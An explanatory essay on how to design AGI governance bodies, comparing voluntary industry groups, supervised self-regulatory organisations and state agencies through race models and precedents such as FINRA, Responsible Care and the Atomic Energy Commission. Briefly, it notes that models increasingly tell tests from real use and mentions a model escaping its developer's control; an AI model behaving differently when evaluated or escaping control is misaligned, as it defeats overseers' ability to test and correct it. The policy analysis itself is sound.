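# How to design an AGI governance body that does good rather than harm

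## What an AGI governance body is, and how it can help or harm

An AGI governance body is a permanent organisation that sets, checks or enforces rules for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive work that people can do. Companies, governments and groups of governments have all proposed such bodies, and some have begun to set them up. A governance body can reduce the danger from AGI, but it can also increase it if the public is reassured by a certificate that means little, or if a hastily written rule stays in force after the knowledge behind it is out of date.

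### AGI and the frontier

Researchers disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems on ten cognitive abilities using the kinds of tests psychologists give people. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, which is much more than any one educated adult can show. He expects such a system within a few years. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says it is hard to judge how close AGI is because there is no clear way to measure general intelligence.

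A duty that took effect "when AGI arrives" would lead to disputes about whether it had arrived. It is easier to write rules for frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, and for the frontier developers who make them. Such a rule needs a threshold, a measured level of capability, computing power or risk at which it begins to apply. Under Hassabis's plan, a model would count as frontier once it passed certain benchmark scores, which the body would choose and regularly update. A drawback of this relative definition is that a model can stop counting as frontier when better models appear, even if it can still help a novice break into a hospital network.

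### Why competing developers may spend too little on safety

A frontier developer has a limited number of chips, and those it uses for safety research cannot also train a stronger model or serve paying customers. The developer keeps the profit from a stronger model, while much of the harm from an unsafe one would fall on rivals and bystanders.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs going through a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one rule held all three to the research effort that is best for them as a group, it would last 69 months and the probability would fall to 4.1 percent. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down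 only part of the way.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then tuned the strength of commercial competition until racing labs in the model chose to put half their computing power into capability research. The model therefore shows how much a common rule could achieve if labs race this hard, but not whether they do. The 69 months is also not the right pace for society, because Gan counts only what the labs stand to gain or lose. Counting harm to everyone else would favor a slower pace, and counting the benefits to customers would favor a faster one.

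This reasoning makes underinvestment likely, though not inevitable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed between zero and full while safety advances at its own steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern that neither firm would gain by departing from. If the risk is high, restraint is the only equilibrium. In between, either is possible, and the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. A governance body could help a lot in that middle range by giving each firm reason to expect restraint from the other and by letting each see what the other has built, because Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide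 new capabilities for a while. The low-risk range is more worrying because the firms weigh only their own profits, so a risk small enough for them to race may be far too large for everyone else.

Evidence on how people behave in such a race is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants, 338 of whom entered the main analysis, chose in every round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. The unsafe move paid more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end. Contrary to the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance, neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent nor participants' personal appetite for risk affected how often they played unsafe. In exploratory analysis, participants were more likely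 to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. They also tended to be more careful when ahead, although that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Participants risked only their own winnings, so the experiment has no bearing on shared catastrophe, but its results fit the idea that developers watch their rivals more closely than the hazard.

AI developers themselves recognize the danger of racing. OpenAI warns in its Charter of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in 2026 that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

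### Four jobs and four legal forms

A governance body can do four things about this.

An AGI governance body can set standards for what developers should do before and after they release a model, such as which tests to run or when to report an accident.

An AGI governance body can run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Passing an evaluation is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be.

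It can enforce, which means attaching a consequence to failure, such as a fine, expulsion or a ban from the market.

An AGI governance body can also coordinate a slowdown, so that all developers hold back together and none falls behind. This coordination is still needed when there are safety standards. In Gan's model, forcing every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 percent to 53.6 percent, because the labs keep racing.

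Hassabis would give all four jobs to one body. It would write the test protocols and examine models up to 30 days before release, at first with the developers' consent. Later, models would have to pass the tests to enter the US market, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger warranted one. *International AI Institutions*, a review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists seven models for international bodies, including some with further tasks such as building scientific consensus, conducting joint research and sharing the benefits of AI. A body can do most of these further tasks without authority over any developer, so designing one for them is a different problem.

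Organisations with quite different legal forms can do the four jobs. One is a voluntary industry body, which companies create by agreement, pay for and may leave. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, though its enforcement powers were still undefined when *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described it.

Such a body is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), which is founded and funded by an industry and writes rules for its members. In a supervised SRO, the law requires firms to join, and a government agency can approve, change or strike down the rules. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

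A state agency is part of government and draws its powers from law. The United States already has a government office that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but testing is only one of the four jobs. An international organisation rests on an agreement between states. Writers on AI tend to use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their example, which promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites.

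### Worley's case for and against

Gordon Worley proposed an SRO for AGI in *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* (2018), before the current plans and when the field had no such organisation. Worley mostly had in mind a voluntary association that benefits its members and shuns those who do not join, but acknowledged that governments sometimes grant SROs statutory power.

Worley gives six reasons for an SRO. It could certify the safety work of AGI researchers. It could coordinate groups that would otherwise compete. Worley supports this with a small payoff game in which two companies race unless somebody penalises racing. It could promote safety in industry and universities without being tied to any one company, university or nation. It could let experts in AGI safety manage the field before the task fell to people with less knowledge or other concerns. It could serve as a clearinghouse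 for research funding. Lastly, it could help establish safety as a legitimate priority among researchers working to make AI more capable.

There are four reasons against, and events have given most of them a sharper edge since 2018.

The SRO might become a guild that keeps out qualified researchers. The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere has made a similar charge about commercial competition, accusing the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

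A governance body might make it seem that more is being done than really is, and so weaken the motive for safety research. Li Jia of Wallstreetcn, relaying reporting by The Information in September 2026, cites a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group. That person doubted that founding such organisations solves the problem, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create them to answer public worry.

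An AGI governance body might promote the wrong incentives and lead to less safe AGI. Worley does not explain how, but finance suggests a likely way. Before the 2008 crisis, the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. The general problem is called regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public.

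Finally, an SRO might draw money and effort away from technical research on safety.

Worley concludes that an SRO would do more good than harm if it is well managed, concentrates on promoting safety, and responds to developments in safety research. Worley states this in one sentence after listing the benefits and harms, without weighing them against each other. Weighing them would have been difficult, because several of the benefits and harms come from the same power. Certification informs the public if the tests are good but misleads it if they are poor. Expert control can keep out competitors as well as the incompetent. A clearinghouse can direct research money well or spend much of it on its own running costs. How people build and run the organisation determines which of these happens, so Worley's conclusion depends almost entirely on the three conditions.

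Almost anyone would agree that an AGI governance body should be well run, focused on safety and up to date, but it is hard to create such a body and keep it that way. The paper names these qualities without saying how to secure them. It doesn't say who appoints the managers and who can dismiss them, what keeps the body focused on safety when the members who fund it want to release a product, or who has to act when a new result shows that an old test is worthless.

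### Beneficial compared with what

Worley's verdict also needs a baseline. A governance body is beneficial if people can expect to be better off with it than without it. Doing some useful things is not enough, because some of them would have happened anyway. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated their own frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and government offices already test models.

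The body may also take the place of better laws. One of Worley's examples of a working SRO is TrustArc, which certifies the privacy practices of web companies. Worley says it has worked well enough to keep governments outside the EU from regulating online privacy much. That is plainly a success for the industry, but whether it is one for the public depends on how good the missing laws would have been. A voluntary AI body that persuaded a legislature to wait would raise the same question, with higher stakes.

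A body that judges models can err by letting dangerous ones through or by blocking safe ones. Suppose that developers have 100 models ready for release, that two are dangerous, and that the developers' own checks would have caught one of them. If the body catches both but wrongly holds back ten safe models, it has prevented one dangerous release and caused ten needless delays. It is beneficial if that release would have done more harm than the ten delays. Now suppose instead that the developers drop their own checks because the body does the testing, and that its tests catch neither dangerous model. Both models then reach the public instead of one, so the body has done harm even though it blocked nothing.

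Wrongly blocking a model is easier to repair than wrongly allowing one, because a developer can release the blocked model a month later but nobody can undo a catastrophe. This is a reason to accept more wrong blocks than wrong approvals, but not a reason to block freely. People also die when a medicine arrives late, and a bad rule repeats its error with every model it covers. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

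The designer of an AGI governance body has to make a series of choices, and the earlier ones narrow the later ones. The first is the body's legal form, which determines whether anyone can compel a developer to take part. The second is the mandate, the legal statement of what the body is for, what it must do and which aim prevails when aims conflict. Managers need the mandate before they start, so the designer then decides how to appoint them, and after that how to keep them independent of the companies they oversee. Next come powers to inspect and penalise, so that the managers' judgements take effect, a procedure for changing the rules, so that those judgements stay current, and agreements with other states, so that they also apply to developers abroad. The limits on the body's own power come last, because the designer cannot set them before knowing what the powers are. Anyone can then check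 the plans of 2026 against the full list.

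## Choose between a voluntary industry body, a supervised one and a state agency

Within one country, a governance body's legal form determines who can make a developer follow a decision it dislikes. In a voluntary body nobody can, because the developer may leave. A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) can with the backing of a government agency, and a state agency can on its own. The voluntary form is the quickest to set up because it needs no new law. Other industries have tried it, and researchers have measured some of the results.

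### The record of voluntary bodies

One of the leading examples of industry self-regulation is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Under the program, every member had to adopt six codes of practice. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing their waste but didn't specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association required no outside check, and in the program's first decade it expelled nobody for falling short.

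*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. The test was possible because US law makes factories report their toxic emissions every year. The sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

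Some chemicals can do far more harm per pound than others, so King and Lenox divided the pounds emitted of each by the amount whose accidental release requires an emergency response. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit. A facility's score was the gap between its actual and predicted emissions, and a company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size.

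Dirtier companies were more likely to join. Members improved more slowly than non-members in the models that compared firms with one another. In a fixed-effects model, which compares each firm with itself over time, the difference was not statistically significant, largely because few firms joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the program did harm, but more confident that it did not help. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 only the non-members improved faster than before.

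Companies chose whether to join, which could bias this comparison. If those that found pollution hardest to cut joined to learn from the others, the program would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution* tried to remove this bias by using facts about a company's other plants. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for example, might push Dow into the program but would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, member companies' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to comparable plants of non-members. In several versions of the analysis, their toxicity-weighted air pollution, adjusted for the size of the workforce, rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to the others, about as much as the average plant's pollution fell in a year.

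Both studies cover the program before 2002, when it had no outside certification. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party checks and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6 percent since 2017. Those figures cover only members, so they don't show whether the newer version works better.

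Worley's example of a working SRO, the privacy certifier TrustArc, has a poor record too. Then called TRUSTe, it gave websites a seal certifying that their privacy practices met a standard. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged it with deceiving consumers. According to the FTC, TRUSTe promised on its website to recheck every company each year, but skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also became a for-profit company in 2008 but didn't make its clients stop describing it as a non-profit. TRUSTe settled the case for $200,000.

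Even before that case, there was evidence that the seal meant little. For *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman looked up the ratings of more than 500,000 popular websites on SiteAdvisor, a service that warns users about bad sites. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 percent of the sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, against 2.5 percent of the rest. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason for some caution, but Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* plausibly argues that when a certifier checks very little, less trustworthy sites are the ones that seek its seal. King and Lenox similarly found that the dirtier chemical companies joined Responsible Care. A frontier developer with weak safeguards would likewise gain a good deal from an easy certificate.

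American nuclear power companies seem to have done better. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which assesses plants. Joseph Rees, whose 1994 study King and Lenox summarise, judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member. Both times the NRC then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

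In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) doubts the claim that insurers deserve much of the credit for the nuclear industry's safety, because insurance and direct regulation were both in place before Three Mile Island and did not prevent it. The whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single airliner, and the government insures losses above that. An AI catastrophe could be even larger, and insurers would have less experience to help them price it.

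INPO is only one case, and it differed from Responsible Care in several ways, including having fewer members and regulation that limited competition among them. King and Lenox put most weight on the sanction, since an operator that ignored INPO risked an order from an agency that could close its plant. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. Responsible Care did not require outsiders to check its members, and TRUSTe, though itself an outsider, often failed to check the companies it certified.

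Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but they compete hard, and no US agency licenses their models as the NRC licenses reactors. King and Lenox could detect the failure of Responsible Care because the law required factories to disclose their emissions. AI developers publish no comparable yearly measure of the danger from their models, so a voluntary AI body could fail in the same way without anyone being able to prove it.

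### The antitrust risk of stronger penalties

Members of a voluntary body could try to fix this by agreeing on real penalties, but antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. King and Lenox give this as one reason why the chemical association's board had little control over its members. A promise to shun any developer that releases a model too early may be a good safety rule, but a court could see it as a group of large companies shutting out a rival. An agreed slowdown carries even greater legal risk, because customers get less than the developers could have sold them.

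Developers have already been sued over much less than a formal agreement. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press. The suit may fail, but it gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against joining anything more formal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who responded to its questions on the issue opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance tells companies what regulators will tolerate, but it would not prevent lawsuits by private customers like the one in September.

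*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes two stronger protections. Congress could write an antitrust exception for safety coordination into the law that sets up the body. Until it does, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defense, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. Either exemption could also shelter a cartel, so it is safer to exempt only rules that a public agency has examined and approved, which is roughly how a supervised SRO works.

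### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private Delaware corporation, as Carlton Fields' *FINRA’s Sky Isn’t Falling (Just Yet)* explains. It writes conduct rules for brokers, runs their qualification exams, monitors firms and punishes violations. It refers suspected fraud and insider trading to its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Responsible Care lacked the legal powers that FINRA has. A brokerage must belong to FINRA to trade securities, so it cannot escape a rule by resigning. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and can add to them or delete them. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's, but this funding creates a conflict of interest. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

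Congress took about half a century to build this system. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, recounts the history in an August 2026 essay for the Cato Institute. In the 1930s the law left stock exchanges and brokers largely to govern themselves. The SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, hoped that the government could keep its shotgun "behind the door" and never use it. Self-regulation fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC power over many more rules and disciplinary decisions. The law did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). An AI body that began as a voluntary industry group and relied on later corrections might not have that long.

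Supervision does not guarantee strictness either. Fortune (2026) reports that FINRA can label high-risk brokers "restricted" but did not use this power on any firm in the first year. A consultancy that advises lawyers in securities disputes found at least 13 firms that deserved the label. Its clients may benefit from such findings, but it used public records, so others can check the count.

### Thomas's case for an AI version, and the replies

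Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a supervised SRO for AI in the April 2026 article. By July the Trump administration was considering a similar body, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

Thomas begins with four difficulties facing any regulator of frontier AI. Competition pushes developers to cut back on safety. Developers know much more about their models than officials do. The technology changes faster than legislation. And some harm could be irreversible, so a court that assigns blame afterwards would be too late to undo it.

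Under the proposal, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above a certain size, measured by computing power, revenue or research spending, to join the SRO. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, the existing industry group, as that SRO. For example, if a new model scored above a set level on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If it released the model without doing so, the SRO could suspend the model and fine the developer, and if the SRO did nothing, the agency could sue.

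Compulsory membership is the strongest part of the case, because a developer that delays a model for testing loses less if its rivals must run the same tests. Staff on loan from the developers would bring their knowledge to the SRO, and industry fees would let it pay market wages, which Thomas puts at roughly $1 million a year for a good AI engineer.

A legislature could give all of this to a state agency instead, as Thomas concedes in the July article. But Thomas argues that Congress does not write laws that let civil servants earn $1 million. In Thomas's account, when Congress wants a fast body with industry expertise, it creates an SRO, as it has done for brokers, the electricity grid and horse racing. This argument rests on the habits of the US Congress, so it has little force in a country whose legislature is willing to pay regulators well.

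Thomas's other reason is that a private SRO would be better protected from political pressure. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, but could not dismiss an SRO's board. This protection is only partial, because the agency that approves the SRO's rules would still answer to the president.

The comparison with FINRA is weakest on the number of members. FINRA has more than 3,000, while an AI SRO might have a dozen. Thomas is surely right that a supervisor can watch a dozen companies more closely. But FINRA can expel one small broker with little effect on the market, while expelling one of a dozen frontier developers would remove a large part of the industry, so the developer might not believe the threat. INPO succeeded with few members, but its members knew that the NRC could close a plant.

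Graham Steele, a senior fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank critical of corporate power, allows an SRO a smaller role. He writes that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but cannot replace one (quoted in Roosevelt Institute, *The Art of Evading Regulation*, 2026). In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), he warns against locking in a system that serves a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. Elizabeth Wilkins, the institute's president, goes further in *Fear Itself* (2026), calling for public power and democratic oversight, with workers and civil society taking part.

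Like Steele, Thomas wants a public agency to have the final say. Thomas also limits the SRO to catastrophic risks, so other laws would have to deal with issues such as job losses and copyright. They differ more over who would gain. Thomas thinks incumbents could not use the rules to keep out newcomers, because complying costs little compared with the billions already needed for a frontier model. Gruver (2026), in *FDR’s lesson for AI regulation*, reverses Steele's worry, arguing that direct government regulation would protect the leading companies. Neither Thomas nor Gruver measures the effect. Thomas's point seems reasonable for a rival that can already afford frontier training, but the rules could still favor one member's way of testing over another's.

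### The constitutional limit on private power

In the United States, a legislature that gives an SRO real power must also satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine, which lets a private body help the government regulate only if public officials keep the final authority. The more a body can force on unwilling companies, the more public supervision it needs. The abstract of Frazier's *Move Fast and Delegate Things* (2026) accepts that there is a serious argument for relying on private experts, because the government lacks expertise and moves slowly, but adds that advocates may overlook the recurring failures of such bodies and the constitutional barriers (Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026).

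FINRA has run into one of these barriers. It tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure that didn't let the SEC review the case first. On November 22, 2024, a federal appeals court ruled two to one that this probably violated the doctrine (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues*, 2025). The ruling was preliminary and left most of FINRA's procedure in place, although the dissenting judge would have stopped the whole proceeding. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the majority noted twice that FINRA was not enforcing any federal law against Alpine. An AI body that enforced a federal safety law might therefore do worse in court.

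In the Cato essay, Frazier points out that an AI SRO could decide whether a company may sell a product it has spent billions of dollars on. Courts would probably want a public official to review such a decision before it took effect. But each added review brings back some of the delay that self-regulation was meant to avoid. The SEC's growing control over FINRA and its predecessors since 1975 shows how an SRO can slowly become more like a government agency.

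Frazier would have private bodies do research, write standards, and run tests and audits. A federal agency would make any decision to compel disclosure, punish a company or stop a release, or would at least review it promptly before it took effect. Frazier also proposes several specialised bodies instead of one, each under an existing agency. A cybersecurity body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a body for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set the threshold for frontier models and a minimum standard for all the tests.

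It makes good sense to divide the work by how coercive it is, but dividing it by type of risk is less convincing. A model that escapes its developer's control does not fall under any existing department, and several bodies could hardly coordinate a slowdown unless one had authority over the rest. Frazier acknowledges that developers might also look for the most lenient body.

Thomas's July article goes partway in the same direction. In the April design, the SRO could suspend a model itself, and minor rule updates could take effect at once. In the July design, the supervisor must approve every new rule, and it keeps suspensions after release and large fines mainly for itself. The later design is more likely to survive in court, but it gives up some of the speed that was a reason for choosing an SRO.

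### How a state agency compares

A private body will usually find it easier to hire AI experts, at least in the United States. But the state still needs experts of its own to supervise an SRO, because a supervisor that cannot repeat a test has to trust the SRO's results. A state regulator can also draw on industry knowledge without an SRO. Thomas notes that the EU's AI Act, for example, leaves technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of people from industry.

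State agencies are often slow to write rules, but governments can act fast in an emergency. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. Thomas reports that the government lifted the controls after informal negotiations. There was no regular procedure with known criteria and a right of appeal. An agency backed by a clear law could provide one.

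A state agency also has a better claim to legitimacy, since it answers to elected officials. Thomas cites a finding that 80 percent of US adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. Thomas argues that companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that an SRO would replace this with a formal, public process. That process could well make their influence easier to see, but nothing would stop the companies from lobbying the supervisor and Congress as well.

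A state agency avoids the legal problem of delegating power to a private body, but recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge an agency's rules and its reading of the law, as *Governing AI Without Agencies* describes. Policy also changes from one president to the next. The article concludes that industry self-regulation will be a main form of AI governance in the United States in the near term. That forecast may well be correct, but it isn't evidence that self-regulation will work.

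### When each form is the better choice

A voluntary body is the better choice when no law is likely soon and the work can be done without compelling companies, such as developing tests or sharing warnings about new dangers. Its members should publish enough for outsiders to check what they do. The body should not issue safety certificates, because the cases of Responsible Care and TRUSTe suggest that companies with something to hide would be keen to get them. If legislators begin to treat the body as a reason to delay a law, it may do more harm than good.

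A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) is the better choice when the state cannot hire the experts it needs and the legislature will pass everything the arrangement requires, including compulsory membership, government approval of the SRO's rules, an antitrust exception and a supervisor able to repeat the SRO's tests. The least careful developer can stay outside if membership is optional, and the supervisor's approval becomes a formality if it has no experts of its own.

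A state agency is the better choice when the state can pay for expertise itself, or when there are so few developers that a self-regulatory organization would amount to two or three companies judging one another. Even where a private body does the testing, a state agency should decide whether to block a release, impose a heavy penalty or order a slowdown.

For the United States, the evidence favors a private self-regulatory organization (SRO) that writes and runs tests, together with an agency that makes the binding decisions. If Congress will create only one, it should create the agency, because an SRO is a voluntary body unless an agency supervises it, and an agency can hire outside testers without an SRO.

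## Write a safety mandate that binds

A legislature that creates an agency, a supervised SRO or both has to write the new body's mandate. Managers rarely need the mandate on an ordinary day, but it matters when a company with a lot of money at stake wants quick approval. A mandate binds if it requires managers to refuse in the right cases and someone can take them to court when they don't.

### The parts of a binding mandate

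AI laws differ in how much they require. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure instead of penalties for companies, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The paper records legal force separately from content, because voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a statute and still carry no penalty for a company that ignores it.

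A binding mandate starts with one primary aim. A body with two aims of equal rank can defend almost any decision by citing whichever aim suits it. Even a safety body will have secondary aims, such as deciding quickly, so the mandate also needs a rule for which aim gives way when they conflict.

The choice between "must" and "may" matters just as much, because a body that fails to stop a dangerous release breaks the law only if its mandate says it must stop one. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010), for example, points out that US offshore drilling law authorises the Secretary of the Interior to cancel leases or permits. The Secretary can leave that power unused.

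The mandate has to specify which developers, models and kinds of harm it covers. Otherwise the managers can turn away an awkward case by saying it is somebody else's job.

Someone outside the body also needs the right to enforce its mandate in court. A developer that thinks the body is too strict has the money and the motive to sue. The people endangered by a lax decision are scattered and may never hear of it. Unless the law lets someone sue on their behalf, the mandate will in practice be enforced only when the body is too strict.

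### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress ended the US government's monopoly on nuclear technology. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made nuclear weapons, to "encourage widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy" and to protect the public from radiation. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, calls the AEC's roles "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Congress left the agency wide discretion over how to combine them.

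Promotion felt more urgent to officials because they feared the Soviet Union would win what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race", and because American utilities hesitated to pay for an unproven technology. Another commissioner, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill the industry at birth.

In January 1956 a group of utilities asked to build a fast breeder reactor, a design much less familiar than the usual one, within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. Michigan's governor asked for the experts' report, and the AEC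 refused.

The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one. They added the word "conditional" to the permit because the company still had to settle the safety questions before it could run the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit on such evidence, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program", which was an acceptable reason under the AEC's mandate.

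Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the expert panel in law and requiring the AEC to publish the panel's reports and hold public hearings. It did not split the agency. Congressional staff had considered a split and advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people.

The conflict returned as reactors grew. The AEC moved money from safety research on existing reactor types to developing breeders, despite complaints from its own regulatory staff. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor core. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one, and the setup differed from a real reactor in other ways, so the result was a warning but didn't prove a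 defect. The AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, partly because the news might have slowed licensing.

Walker, who was the official historian of the AEC's successor, reports that AEC staff often imposed safety requirements against the industry's wishes, and does not portray the agency as careless. The harm Walker documents is mostly lost trust and hidden information, not deaths. By the early 1970s critics could plausibly read any reassurance from the AEC as salesmanship, and Congress abolished the agency in 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation and a separate agency took over promotion, both starting work on January 19, 1975. Safety was not the only motive for the split, because President Nixon had asked for an agency that could license reactors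 faster after the Arab oil embargo. The IAEA still combines promotion with inspection.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an office of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the lease revenue, issued drilling permits and inspected rigs. On April 20, 2010, the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped.

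President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. It traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, but also faulted MMS. The law required MMS to pursue the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil while protecting people and the environment, but MMS had neither a clear mission nor adequate guidance for balancing the two. The government wanted revenue and the industry wanted quick permits, and together they often pushed MMS toward development. MMS kept revenue collection in a separate division, but that was not enough to protect its safety work.

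MMS tried under several administrations to make companies run a documented safety management system that covered their contractors. The industry objected, and MMS didn't adopt the rule until September 2010, five months after the blowout. It also dropped a plan to collect more data on accidents after the White House budget office accepted the industry's complaints about cost.

Mandatory wording in MMS's rules did not always help. The commission's fourth chapter, reprinted in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011), describes a request BP made on April 16, days before the blowout, to set a cement plug 3,300 feet below the seabed. The rules normally allowed no more than 1,000 feet, and any exception had to be at least as safe. An MMS official spoke with BP and approved the request in less than 90 minutes. The commission could not tell what steps, if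 any, the official took to compare the safety of the two depths. MMS had given its staff neither training nor a procedure for making the comparison.

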